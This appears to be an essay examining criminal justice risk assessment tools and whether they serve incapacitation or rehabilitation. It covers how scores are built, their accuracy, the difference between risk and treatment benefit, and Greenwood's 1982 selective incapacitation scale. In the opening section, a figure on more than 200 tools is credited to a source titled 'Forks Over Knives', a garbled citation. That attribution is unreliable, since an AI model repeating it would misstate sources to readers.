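# Incapacitation and rehabilitation as aims of risk assessment tools in criminal justice

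## Incapacitation, rehabilitation and what a risk score is

A risk assessment tool in criminal justice is a fixed procedure that uses facts about a person (age, past convictions, sometimes work or drug use) to estimate the chance of a later event, usually a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts, prisons and parole boards consult these estimates when deciding whom to confine, whom to release and on what terms. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) report in *Forks Over Knives* that more than 200 such tools are in use around the world.

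A high risk score can be a reason to hold someone longer or to give them more help. In Virginia, a score of 44 or more on the state's instrument for sexual offences raises the top of the recommended sentencing range by 300%, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Canadian correctional psychologists developed a treatment doctrine called risk-need-responsivity. Its first rule, as set out in Public Safety Canada's *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (2007), is to match the level of service to the person's risk, so that the people with the highest scores get the most intensive help.

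Critics such as Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that tools used mainly for prediction end up contributing to confinement. Monahan and Skeem's *Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing* (2016) describes courts using risk assessment to confine or treat high-risk people, but also to keep low-risk people out of prison.

### The purposes of punishment

American federal law gives a criminal sentence four purposes, which Justice Elena Kagan lists in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tapia v. United States* (2011). Retribution is punishment that fits the seriousness of the crime. Deterrence discourages crime through the threat of punishment. Incapacitation prevents crime by confining or restricting a person so that they cannot commit it. The statute describes this purpose as "to protect the public from further crimes of the defendant". Rehabilitation prevents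 crime by changing a person's circumstances, skills, health or thinking, and Congress listed training, medical care and other treatment for this purpose.

Forecasts are of little use for retribution, which punishes people for what they have done. Retributivists mostly object to forecasts, because they think people should lose their liberty for breaking the law, not for being likely to break it. Deterrence depends on how people react to threats, which the tools don't estimate. Incapacitation and rehabilitation both concern what a particular person will do next, so the debate over risk scores is mostly between these two aims.

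Incapacitation and rehabilitation can call for different sentences, as they did in Alejandra Tapia's case. A trial judge gave her 51 months for smuggling people into the United States, partly so that she would be in prison long enough to finish a 500-hour drug programme. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that federal judges may not impose or lengthen a prison term in order to rehabilitate someone, though they may consider treatment when they set probation or supervised release. They may still lengthen a prison term to protect the public.

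Officials use risk scores at several points in a case. Before trial, judges consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant and on what conditions. At sentencing, judges consult them when choosing between prison and a sentence in the community, and when setting the length of the sentence. Prison staff use scores to assign people to programmes and security levels. Parole boards use them to decide on early release, and parole officers to decide how closely to supervise someone afterwards. Virginia uses separate instruments for drug, fraud and larceny cases to identify people with low scores whom judges might punish without prison.

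### How developers build a score

Greene and colleagues retrace how the researcher Grant Duwe made MnSTARR, a tool used by Minnesota's prison system. He began with past cases of 11,375 men who left the state's prisons between 2003 and 2006. As the target variable, the recorded outcome that a tool predicts, he chose reconviction for a criminal offence within four years of release. He kept eight of more than 100 candidate inputs, including total felony convictions, drug convictions and past failures under supervision. He divided the scores into four risk levels, with cut-offs that vary by sex and by type of reoffending. Staff score each man when he arrives and again before he leaves, after updating anything that has changed, such as a course of drug treatment. The final score guides how closely officers supervise him after release.

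Duwe could have made most of these choices differently. Recidivism, or reoffending, has no agreed legal definition, and how common it looks depends heavily on the measure. Within three years of release from jail or prison, police rearrest two-thirds of people, while half are incarcerated again for a new crime or a parole violation, according to the CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020). The rate also depends on how long researchers follow people. Greene and colleagues cite a study of a violence tool in which 15% of people counted as violent reoffenders after three and a half years, 31% after six and 43% after ten. All of these measures miss crimes that nobody reports.

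The usual way to weigh the inputs is logistic regression. If *p* is the probability of the outcome and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the inputs, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

and a computer finds the weights *b* that best fit the past cases. The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of the outcome. Raising *e* to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 for a pending charge, for example, would mean that the odds of a new arrest are twice as high for people with a pending charge as for otherwise similar people without one. It would not follow that dropping the charge halves anyone's odds, because the weights record what goes along with arrest and may have nothing to do with what causes it.

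Developers can round these weights into points that a clerk could add up by hand. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for bail decisions from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, seems to have been built this way. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that its points appear to be odds ratios from a logistic regression, rounded to the nearest whole number. Its developers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions to build the tool and tested it on more than 500,000 others, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*.

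Suppose police arrest a man of 21 for theft. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court hearing last year. The points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him three scores:

| Fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not an input | 2 | not an input |
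| Charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not an input |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Score on the final scale | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | 2 out of 6, no "violence flag" |

At 23, with everything else the same, he would have 5 points for a new arrest and a final score of 4. At 21 but without the pending charge, he would have 4 points and a final score of 3.

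Before a court system starts using the tool, local officials write a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release, though the judge still makes the decision. The scores do not include conditions themselves, so two counties could attach quite different ones to the same score of 5.

Cut-offs, the scores at which a person passes from one category to the next, involve a further choice. Static-99, a common tool for sexual offending, runs from 0 to 12, and a score of 6 or more counts as high risk. Van Ginneken (2019) reports in *The Use of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* that 59% of the men in that category in the first validation study reoffended violently within 15 years. The researchers found no such offence for the other 41%. A higher cut-off would label fewer people who never reoffend as high risk, but would miss more of those who do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi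 call this a normative matter, and the right cut-off surely depends on the action that follows, since a mistaken "high risk" label can lead to extra years in prison or to a few afternoons on an unnecessary course.

Most tools in use appear to rest on older statistical methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world case of advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, which uses a random forest, a method that pools the votes of many decision trees. Even COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137 inputs whose maker publishes little about how it works, seems to behave much like a weighted sum. The evidence that machine learning predicts crime better is mixed, perhaps because the inputs are few and simple. Machine learning models are also harder to inspect. Although few tools appear to use advanced machine learning, the European Union's AI Act classes recidivism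 risk assessment as a high-risk use of AI, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes.

### How accurate the scores are

The obvious measure, the share of predictions that turn out right, misleads when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC, or area under the curve. Take at random one person who reoffended and one who did not: the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the reoffender the higher score. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1. (The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches against the share of other people whom it wrongly flags.)

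Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the main figures. In a review of six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. AUCs for sentencing tools ranged from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82, but only from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. An older analysis of 68 studies found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. The tools therefore do clearly better than chance but still rank roughly a quarter to a third of pairs in the wrong order.

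The sentencing figures come from *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), a review of 36 studies of almost 600,000 people. AUCs were typically higher in small studies and in studies whose authors included the tool's developers, which is a reason to trust the narrower range more. The evidence for that range is still not strong. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias, often because researchers could see only one state's records and lost track of anyone who moved away. They add that their rating scale comes from medicine and may be too strict for crime data.

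An AUC also measures only rank order, so halving every probability that a tool produces would leave its AUC unchanged. "High risk" might therefore mean a 30% chance of reoffending or a 70% chance, and the AUC cannot show which. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, both for Static-99. In one of them, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. The lack of calibration evidence seems worse for incapacitation than for treatment, because a prison with 50 places on a course can fill them from a ranking, but a judge considering confining someone for public safety needs to know how large the danger is.

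### Static and dynamic factors

Whether a person can lower their score depends on the tool's inputs. Static factors, such as age at first arrest or the number of past convictions, are ones the person cannot change. Dynamic factors, such as employment, friends and current drug use, can change. On a scale of static factors, someone with a history of drug abuse keeps the points for it however long they stay clean, and a new offence can only add more. The Public Safety Assessment uses age, the current charge, criminal record and past court attendance, so the 21-year-old in the example could find work and finish a drug course without changing his score.

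Criminal records already contain static factors, and van Ginneken reports that assessors score them more consistently than dynamic factors and that they predict better. A developer who wants only the highest AUC therefore has some reason to leave out the factors that treatment staff could help change.

Histories of the field usually sort the tools into four generations. For much of the first half of the twentieth century, probation officers, psychologists and psychiatrists judged risk from training and experience, and in the 1950s and 1960s parole boards used such clinical judgements to release people once they seemed reformed. In the 1970s faith in prison treatment faded, and scales made up mostly of static factors came into use, such as the American Salient Factor Score of 1974. These scales predicted reoffending better than professionals did, and they suited a policy of confining likely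 reoffenders for longer. From around 1980 researchers added dynamic factors to produce risk-and-needs tools, the best known being the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. The newest generation adds case management. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory of 2004, for example, is meant to guide supervision and treatment from intake until the case closes.

Older designs remain in use. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the Public Safety Assessment statewide, and it uses the same kind of inputs as tools from the 1970s. Public Safety Canada concedes that static scales "can suffice" when the only aim is to find high-risk people and control them through incapacitation or strict monitoring, but calls that aim short-sighted because people change. However, adding needs to a tool does not determine how officials will use it. Barabas and colleagues point to judges who cited needs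 scores at sentencing, although the scores were meant to guide probation.

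## How the choice of what to predict limits what a tool can aim at

When Grant Duwe built MnSTARR for Minnesota's prisons, he chose to predict which men would receive a new conviction within four years. He could instead have tried to predict which of them would gain most from drug treatment, but that would have needed different data and might well have ranked the men differently. Researchers call this stage problem formulation, which means turning a broad goal, such as public safety, into a task for a model. It settles which outcome to predict, which people to score, which options officials have and what counts as success. Critics of risk assessment argue that these choices can commit a tool to incapacitation before anyone has used it.

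### From a goal to a prediction task

A model needs a recorded outcome as its target variable, so an employer who wants "good" staff might choose sales figures because they are easy to count. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use this example to introduce a longer case, which one of them observed while working for six months as a data scientist at a large American company.

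A subsidiary of the company collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans, and sold these leads to dealers. Its project manager wanted leads of better "quality". The team defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance, so it had to match people with dealers. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team fell back on credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. People in the business believed that a score above 500 made a loan much more likely, so the team tried to predict who was above 500. For people near that line, the models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

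The change of task would have mattered a good deal to people who wanted loans. Nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer under the matching plan, but people scoring below 500 would have reached none under the later one. Passi and Barocas don't claim that matching was clearly fairer, since it would have copied whatever prejudices the dealers had. They were struck that the team never openly debated the ethics of either version. The choice depended far more on the cost and availability of data.

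The available data limit what criminal justice tools can predict. Courts and police record arrests, convictions and missed hearings, so developers can build tools to predict those outcomes. No agency has a record of how a person would have fared under a different sentence. Arrests are also only a stand-in for crime. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the model's weights will reflect that, and ordinary testing won't reveal the error because the test data contain the same skewed arrests. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests checking whether a proposed target variable predicts other, related outcomes. That could expose a poor measure of crime, but it would not show which programme works.

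### What each choice leaves out

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the choices that surround a model and uses bail as one of its two running examples. The catalogue applies to the case of the 21-year-old arrested for theft and scored on the Public Safety Assessment.

The goal of a bail system might be to jail fewer people while keeping the public safe. Developers reduce this goal to a few recorded outcomes, usually arrest and failure to appear. A judge might also care that a defendant would lose his job in jail or that he looks after a younger sister, but neither fact affects his scores. Some researchers use the term omitted payoff bias for the problem of a decision doing well on the measured outcome but badly on goals that were not measured.

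The population consists of people whom police have arrested, so the scores have no bearing on why police arrested one man and not his neighbour, or on how to prevent a first arrest. The data cover even fewer people, because developers can observe missed hearings and new arrests only for defendants whom judges released. If judges released nobody with a certain kind of record, developers must either extrapolate from other people or assume that everyone with that kind of record would have offended. Mitchell and colleagues think that assumption is unlikely to hold.

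Researchers also often reduce a bail judge's options to two, release or detention, or to three if they include money bail. A longer list might include text reminders before each hearing, bus fare to court, drug counselling, help finding work, or even policies for a whole neighbourhood. A fairness test can show that a court spreads its decisions evenly across groups, but not that any of those decisions is a good one. For rehabilitation, leaving support off the list is perhaps the most damaging omission, because nobody will then compare it with detention.

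Developers usually choose a target variable that measures what happens under only one decision. A defendant's score typically estimates the chance that he will be arrested if a judge releases him. It does not include a separate estimate for release with counselling, and developers treat the outcome under detention as already known.

The usual measures of success also leave out some effects of jailing people. They count each decision separately, although jailing one person can affect a whole family. They count mistakes of the same type equally, although one defendant might lose his job over a month in jail and another might lose very little.

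### Correlates and causes

Barabas and colleagues begin their critique with how developers choose inputs. Regression identifies correlates, not causes, so past arrests can predict later arrests well without explaining why anyone offends.

An official who reads a high score on a scale of static factors learns that release is risky, but not what would make it safer. Barabas and colleagues write that a static score "can only suggest what should not be done (i.e. release)".

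Adding criminogenic needs, such as unemployment and drug use, gives a tool inputs that officials can try to change, but developers still select and weight them by regression, which doesn't show whether changing them would reduce reoffending. Suppose that people on parole who are out of work return to prison more often than people with jobs. A job may keep people out of trouble, or employers may turn away heavy drinkers whose drinking leads to their arrests. Unemployment could have the same weight either way, but a job placement scheme would help only if work itself makes the difference. The weight also doesn't show how much has to change, such as how many hours of therapy a person would need.

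Barabas and colleagues put much of the blame on regression, which seems slightly mistaken. Regression would give a sound estimate of a programme's effect if it were applied to data from an experiment that assigned places at random. The problem is that developers fit it to ordinary records and want only a forecast.

One criticism of adding needs to a risk regression is that the tools treat needs as universal, although the theories and data behind them are mostly about white men. Research on women who offend points to childhood sexual abuse, addiction and lack of work as causes. But developers choose inputs mainly for accuracy across the whole sample, so a cause that matters mostly for a smaller group can be left out.

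The lists also favour needs that a treatment plan for one person can address, such as attitudes, and leave out wider social conditions. Some influential developers defend this, calling it a myth that the roots of crime lie in structured inequality and pointing out that antisocial thinking better predicts who will be rearrested. Barabas and colleagues, drawing on Prins and Reich's *Can we avoid reductionism in risk reduction?* (2018), reply that this confuses the causes of crime with the causes of differences between individuals. If nearly everyone in a sample grew up poor, poverty cannot explain why police rearrested some of them and not others. A regression will therefore give poverty almost no weight, even if it is why most of them first got into trouble.

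How much this matters depends on who uses the tool. A parole officer has to choose among the people on a caseload and can do little about poverty. But a legislature choosing between prison places and housing could make a serious mistake if it treated a tool's weights as a list of the causes of crime.

The remaining drawback is that regression does not separate a cause of rearrest from something that merely accompanies it. Prins and Reich illustrate this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

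hostility to the police ← intensive policing → rearrest

Intensive policing leads to more rearrests and makes people resent the police. Assessors may record that resentment as "antisocial cognition", which many tools count as a criminogenic need. People with hostile attitudes will then have more rearrests than others, so attitudes will predict rearrest well even though they don't cause it. A course that improved everyone's opinion of the police would therefore not reduce the number of rearrests, which would fall only if policing changed.

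The diagram is hypothetical, but Seth Prins has found evidence for part of it in surveys that followed 500 Pittsburgh public school boys from age 7 to 28. According to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, each arrest or conviction increased a boy's later antisocial attitudes and behaviour and the number of his friends who broke the law. Prins adjusted for school performance, mental health, parents and neighbourhood, among other things. His result supports an arrow from law enforcement to attitudes, at least when the police arrest someone. It doesn't show whether attitudes also affect rearrest. If they do, a course on attitudes could still help.

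Other researchers have made similar criticisms of the field as a whole. *Criminogenic risk assessment* (2021), a review of existing reviews, calls three steps contestable: from prediction to intervention, from prediction to explanation, and from a person's having been criminalised to their being criminal. *Cumulative Risk as a Marker of Social Context* discusses the finding that the number of risk factors a person has seems to matter more than which ones they are. This should concern anyone who treats a list of needs as a treatment plan, because a count may predict crime quite well and still give a caseworker no idea where to begin.

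### Risk and benefit

The argument is stronger, and easier to check, when put as a difference between two quantities. Take people with characteristics *x*. Let *Y*₀ be 1 if a person would commit an offence in the coming year without a certain programme, and 0 if not. Let *Y*₁ be the same for a year with the programme. Then

risk(*x*) = P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *x*)

benefit(*x*) = P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *x*) − P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *x*)

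The benefit of a programme is its treatment effect, which here means how much it reduces a person's chance of offending. Researchers can estimate the risk, the chance of an offence without the programme, from records of people who didn't take it. To estimate the benefit, they also need the chance of an offence with the programme, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Researchers therefore compare groups of people who did and didn't take the programme, ideally groups formed at random.

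Such comparisons are fairly rare. Barabas and colleagues cite a large survey in which only 16% of evaluations of American criminal justice programmes used randomised experiments. Some people object to placing prisoners in a group that gets no help, although medicine has long had rules for doing this ethically. Experiments are also slow because researchers may have to wait years to see who reoffends.

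Detention appears to avoid the whole difficulty. A man in a cell cannot burgle a house, so officials can take the chance of an offence in the community during detention to be zero. The benefit of detaining him is then

P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *x*) − 0 = risk(*x*)

and a risk score supplies all of it. A court can therefore run a policy of confinement on risk alone, while rehabilitation needs treatment effects. This asymmetry is the best form of the claim that predictive tools lean towards incapacitation, because it assumes nothing about the motives of developers or judges.

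In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) likewise describe incapacitation as better suited to a predictive formulation than rehabilitation is. They use "predictive optimization" to mean systems that use machine learning to make predictions about individuals and then make decisions about those individuals based on those predictions. COMPAS is one of their eight case studies. They are responding to Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that many policy problems need only a prediction. Their example is deciding whether to take an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because carrying one has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues say they have found no policy problem in which officials could find the best action without considering its effects. Detention comes closer than most to being such a problem, but only if officials ignore what happens after release.

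Consider an invented example with three people and one place on a programme:

| Person | Chance of an offence in a year | Chance with the programme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| C | 15% | 14% | 1 point |

An official who ranks A and B by risk gives the place to A, which lowers the chance of an offence by 3 percentage points. Ranking them by benefit would give the place to B and lower the chance by 20 points. The risk figures are perfectly accurate in both cases, so a better AUC would not have helped. The mistake is using risk as a measure of benefit.

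The two rankings need not conflict. If the programme cut everyone's chance by a third, A's would fall by 20 points, B's by about 13 and C's by 5, so ranking people by risk would also rank them by benefit. The rule that the most intensive help should go to the highest-risk people would then work well, but it works badly if some high-risk people, like A in the table, hardly respond to the help on offer. Risk scores alone don't show which of these is the case.

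Wang and colleagues give a similar example from education. A model may correctly predict that two students will leave school, one because she is failing and the other because he is moving to another city. Extra lessons could keep only the first student in school. They also discuss a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to estimate the risk of harm to children. A family may get a high score because of poverty or abuse. Money could relieve the poverty, but the score does not distinguish between the two reasons.

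Now suppose that the official can detain people for a year, and that detention makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to offend in each of the three years after release. For simplicity, assume that nobody commits more than one offence a year. Detention then adds an average of 0.30 offences per person after release. During the year itself, it prevents an average of 0.60 offences for A, 0.40 for B and 0.15 for C. Overall, detaining A prevents 0.30 offences and detaining B prevents 0.10, but detaining C adds 0.15.

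Because the later harm is the same for all three, the risk ranking still puts them in the right order for detention. But the official also needs to know the risk level below which to stop detaining people, and risk scores alone don't provide it. That threshold is 30% here and would be zero if detention did no later harm. So if the aim is less crime overall, confinement also requires an estimate of the treatment effect. A weaker asymmetry remains, since officials can confine people on risk alone but cannot know from risk alone whether doing so prevents crime in the long run. How closely real prisons resemble the invented one is an empirical question, and the measured effects of imprisonment vary.

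### What a forecast assumes about past treatment

The example gave each person's chance of offending without the programme, but developers seldom have that number. Their records cover people whom officials treated in many different ways, so the predicted probability is an average over those treatments.

Suppose officials had given the programme to three-quarters of people like B in the past. The recorded rate would then be 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%, and a tool built on those records would score B at 25%. An official might see that fairly low figure and give B's place to someone else, which would raise B's chance to 40%. The forecast was accurate for people treated as B's predecessors were, but it became wrong for B when the official acted on it.

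This problem has occurred in hospitals. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted which patients would have to return to hospital and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did return less often, because doctors tended to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital had used the score to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

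Past treatment can also push a score up. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no record who faces a drug charge. A tool rates him as high risk, and the judge sentences him to five years in prison. There, a cellmate extorts money from him and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man for the gang. A validation study would count the tool's prediction as a success, though he might have harmed nobody if he had been given probation.

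Effects like this can become part of the data from which developers build the next tool. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen ask the reader to suppose that judges used to imprison people with blue hair more readily, and that prison makes people more likely to offend. Blue hair would then predict reoffending:

blue hair → prison → reoffending

Hair colour would predict violence only because of how judges had sentenced people, so it would predict nothing among people who had all gone to prison or all stayed out. Membership of a violent extremist group would probably predict violence whatever the sentence. Giving points for either factor would make a tool look accurate, so an ordinary accuracy check would not distinguish between them.

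Developers could look for such patterns by comparing people who received the same type of sentence, but Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no tool whose developers have done so. The designers of a 1998 British reconviction scale acknowledged that their method took no account of any effect of the sentence. That scale strongly influenced COMPAS, whose documentation does not mention the problem. Terrell is fictional, however, and Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not try to identify real cases. They show that scores could be partly self-fulfilling and that the usual validation studies would miss this. The size of the distortion depends on how much past scores or similar judgements changed sentences, and on how much the sentences changed behaviour.

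Their remedy is to have tools produce a separate prediction for each available sentence, such as one for prison and another for probation. If the two predictions agree, a judge can be more confident that the risk comes from the person rather than the sentence. If they differ, the defence can argue that the harsher sentence would create some of the risk. The difference between the predictions is a treatment effect, so such a tool would give a judge much of the information needed to aim at rehabilitation.

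### Whether a probability is neutral

Defenders of risk assessment reply that the aim depends on what officials do in response to a probability, not on the probability itself. Given a 60% chance of a new arrest, one official may detain a man, another may find him a place on a drug course, and a third may do both. Similarly, the local officials who write a Release Conditions Matrix for the Public Safety Assessment can choose court reminders or jail as the response to risk scores.

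Barabas and colleagues accept Monahan and Skeem's distinction between tools for predicting reoffending and tools for reducing it, and they note that most tools now in use follow the risk-need-responsivity doctrine. *Punishing Risk* (2018) reports many supporters' promise that risk assessment at sentencing would turn courts away from retribution and towards public safety through rehabilitation. Without the tools, judges would still make forecasts. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen say they have no objection in principle to risk tools, because a judge who privately thinks a defendant dangerous can set off the same chain of events, and researchers would find that judgement much harder to study.

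Predicting treatment effects is not inherently more humane than predicting risk. Passi and Barocas describe how some American universities predict how much a discount would sway each applicant, which is a treatment effect. A university can then take a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one poor student's fees and split it among four richer students who need the money less but would otherwise go elsewhere. The university gains $240,000 over four years.

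So the reply is correct about the number, and it suggests judging a tool together with the decisions that follow from it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* similarly argues that designing a fair algorithm is like designing a fair policy, and requires attention to consequences in the particular setting. But somebody has already chosen what the number predicts before officials receive it. If it predicts how likely a man is to miss court, and the options are release and detention, a high score counts in favour of detention. A text message might get him to the hearing, and in one study reminders did reduce missed hearings, but the score doesn't measure how he would respond to one. For this reason, Barabas and colleagues argue that even bail is a decision about how to intervene and not just a forecast.

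They also warn that enthusiasm for machine learning may lead institutions to restate their aims in whatever form suits a predictive model. The car-loan team did something like this when it changed its goal from finding people a willing dealer to dividing them at a score of 500. It is harder to establish whether courts and prisons have done the same, because static scales spread when faith in rehabilitation was already fading.

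Critics tend to overlook that a risk score carries some information about who could benefit from help. A person's chance of offending cannot fall below zero, so a programme cannot reduce it by more than their risk without the programme. In the example, C's risk could fall by at most 15 points even with a perfect programme, so an official who knew that B's would fall by 20 could rule C out from the risk score alone. This is a reasonable argument for not giving scarce places to low-risk people. To choose between A and B, whose risks could each fall by 20 points or more, the official would need to know how each responds to the programme.

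## Greenwood's 1982 proposal to use a score to choose who stays in prison

In 1982 Peter Greenwood, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, proposed a score for deciding which convicted robbers and burglars should stay in prison longest. Its stated purpose was confinement. Greenwood and Abrahamse (1982) thought that treatment programmes had failed in evaluations and that the evidence on deterrence was too weak to guide sentences. In *Selective Incapacitation*, they therefore called incapacitation "the only utilitarian basis for rationalizing differences in sentence severity".

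Selective incapacitation means giving longer prison sentences to people who are likely to offend often and shorter ones to everyone else, to prevent more crime with the same number of cells. Greenwood popularized the term, but von Hirsch and Gottfredson, two critics of the idea, trace it to earlier work by Greenberg.

### The survey and the seven items

In the late 1970s RAND asked 2,190 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas how many crimes they had committed in the one or two years before their arrest. Among those who admitted any robberies, half reported fewer than 5 a year, but a tenth reported more than 87. For burglary the figures were 6 and 230.

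If a few men commit most of the robberies, it matters a great deal which men are in the cells. Greenwood and Abrahamse took the 781 men convicted of robbery or burglary whose rates they could calculate and looked for facts that went along with a high rate. They settled on seven, worth one point each:

- an earlier conviction for the same type of crime
- more than half of the previous two years behind bars
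- a conviction before the age of 16
- time in a state or federal juvenile institution
- heroin or barbiturate use in the previous two years
- heroin or barbiturate use as a juvenile
- work for less than half of the previous two years

A man with 0 or 1 points counted as a low-rate offender, one with 2 or 3 as medium-rate, and one with 4 or more as high-rate. Convicted robbers in California averaged 2.0 robberies a year in the low-rate group, 10.1 in the medium-rate group and 30.8 in the high-rate group.

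Recent drug use and unemployment are dynamic factors, and a tool meant to direct treatment would list both as needs. In Greenwood's scale, they count toward a longer sentence. The scale also estimates how many crimes a person commits in a year, while most tools predict whether he will reoffend at all.

### Counting the crimes averted

The basic calculation is

crimes averted = *λ* × *T*

where *λ* is the number of crimes a person would commit in a year of freedom and *T* is the number of years in custody. Suppose California gives a cell to a high-rate robber for a year instead of to a low-rate one. By RAND's averages, the exchange prevents 30.8 − 2.0 = 28.8 more robberies, and the state doesn't need another cell.

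To estimate the effect on a whole state, Greenwood and Abrahamse also had to allow for how often courts catch and imprison people. They used a standard model:

share of time free = 1 / (1 + *λqJS*)

Here *q* is the chance that a crime leads to arrest and conviction, *J* is the chance that a conviction leads to incarceration, and *S* is the average time served in years. For a man who commits 10 crimes a year, with *q* = 0.03, *J* = 0.5 and *S* = 2, the product *λqJS* is 0.3. He is free for 1/1.3 of the time, or 77%, so prison prevents 23% of the crimes he would otherwise commit.

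Greenwood and Abrahamse then imagine a place with 100 offenders. Ninety commit 5 crimes a year and ten commit 55. If everyone who goes to prison serves two years, there are about 18 prisoners at any time and 599 crimes a year. If officials could recognise the ten and keep them all locked up, along with eight of the others, there would be 410 crimes a year. In practice officials have to rely on an imperfect sign, such as drug use. Suppose 8 of the ten and 22 of the ninety use drugs. Terms of three years for drug users and about 19 months for everyone else would leave the number of prisoners at 18 and reduce crime by 5%, to 569. Much of the burden would fall on the 22 low-rate drug users, who would each serve an extra year whenever a court imprisoned them.

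For California, the most selective policy would send low-rate and medium-rate robbers to jail for a year and lengthen the prison terms of high-rate robbers from about four years to more than eight. Greenwood and Abrahamse projected 20% fewer robberies by adults with no increase in the number of prisoners. They expected much less benefit in Texas, because prisoners there reported far fewer crimes. Locking up 10% more robbers in Texas would reduce robbery by only 3%.

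### Why the projected gains shrank

The projection quickly attracted attention. Legislators in some states introduced bills to adopt selective incapacitation, and an experimental programme in Illinois began testing the scale. Christy Visher then reanalysed the survey for a National Academy of Sciences panel, which published her work, *The Rand Inmate Survey*, in 1986. She confirmed that a small group of men reported most of the crimes. But when she put RAND's published numbers into RAND's own model, the projected fall in California robberies was 13%, not 20%.

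Part of the gap seems to come from an error in RAND's table of inputs. The table lists 20,471 low-rate robbers who are free 93% of the time, which would put about 1,400 of them behind bars at any moment. But it also lists 3,480 of them as behind bars, which would require roughly 50,000 low-rate robbers. With 50,000, the model gives Visher's figure of 13%. The policy does not prevent robberies by low-rate men, so a larger number of them makes the percentage fall in robberies smaller.

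Even 13% was optimistic, because the model assumed that men would go on robbing for much longer than their sentences. Visher cites an estimate that robbers have, on average, at most seven years of offending left. An eight-year term would therefore keep many men in prison after they would have stopped offending. Models that include the length of criminal careers give a fall of 5 to 10%.

The result also depended heavily on the cut-off. RAND defined high-rate offenders as the most active quarter, but a cut-off of 4 points put 43% of California's incarcerated robbers in the high-rate group. Visher raised the cut-off to 5, which reduced the group to 22%, and used her own, lower estimates of offending rates. With these changes, robberies would have risen by about 6%, because more men would have received one-year terms. In Michigan, where most robbers already served long prison terms, the original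 cut-off would have increased robberies by 33% and nearly halved the number of prisoners.

The scale was also poor at identifying high-rate offenders. By their own account, 55% of the men it labelled high-rate did not offend at high rates. Its low-rate labels were more accurate, with 76% correct. Visher suggests that such a scale could help officials decide whom not to imprison. This would still use risk for incapacitation, but would leave fewer people in prison.

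The item on earlier convictions was partly circular. RAND had official records only for men in prison, so every man in a local jail scored zero on it. The item therefore helped to identify the men whom judges had already sent to prison rather than jail. All seven items were matched to crimes that the men had committed before the survey, so nobody had yet shown that the scale could forecast future crimes.

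### Punishment for crimes not yet committed

Suppose two men commit the same robbery, and one gets a year in jail while the other gets eight years in prison because of his score. The second man serves seven extra years for robberies he has not committed and, given the error rate, might never have committed. Visher lists von Hirsch and Gottfredson among the critics who consider that error rate unacceptable.

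Greenwood and Abrahamse reply that courts and parole boards already detain people for what they might do, with less accurate methods. If a long sentence counts as a prediction of a high rate of offending, the sentences the men were serving classified 42% of them correctly, and the scale classified 51% correctly. Greenwood and Abrahamse add that deterrence should trouble people more, since it means locking up one person to prevent crimes by others. They would also have legislators set minimum terms according to what offenders deserve and use the score only to fill the remaining cells.

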